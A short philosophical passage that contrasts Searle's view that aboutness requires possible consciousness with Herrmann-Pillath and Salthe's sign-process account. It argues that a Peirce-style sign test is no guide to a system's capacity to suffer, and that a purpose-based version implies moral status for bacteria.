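In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) holds that a belief can be about something while nobody is thinking of it, but only if the belief could in principle become conscious. On his view, a state that passed Peirce's test but could never become conscious would not really be about anything. Herrmann-Pillath and Salthe, by contrast, hold that mental phenomena emerge from sign processes, so mind cannot be used to explain signs. They say that mental characteristics could emerge in any physical structure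 with such processes, not that they do.

Failing the test would not show that a system lacks feelings either. Searle mentions undirected anxiety, a conscious state that is not about anything, and a system could in principle have feelings of that kind without containing any signs. So if moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, the test is no guide to it, whether a system passes or fails. If moral status depends on having purposes of one's own, the purpose version of the test is relevant, but anyone who accepts that natural selection can give a system purposes would have to grant moral status to bacteria or add a further condition.
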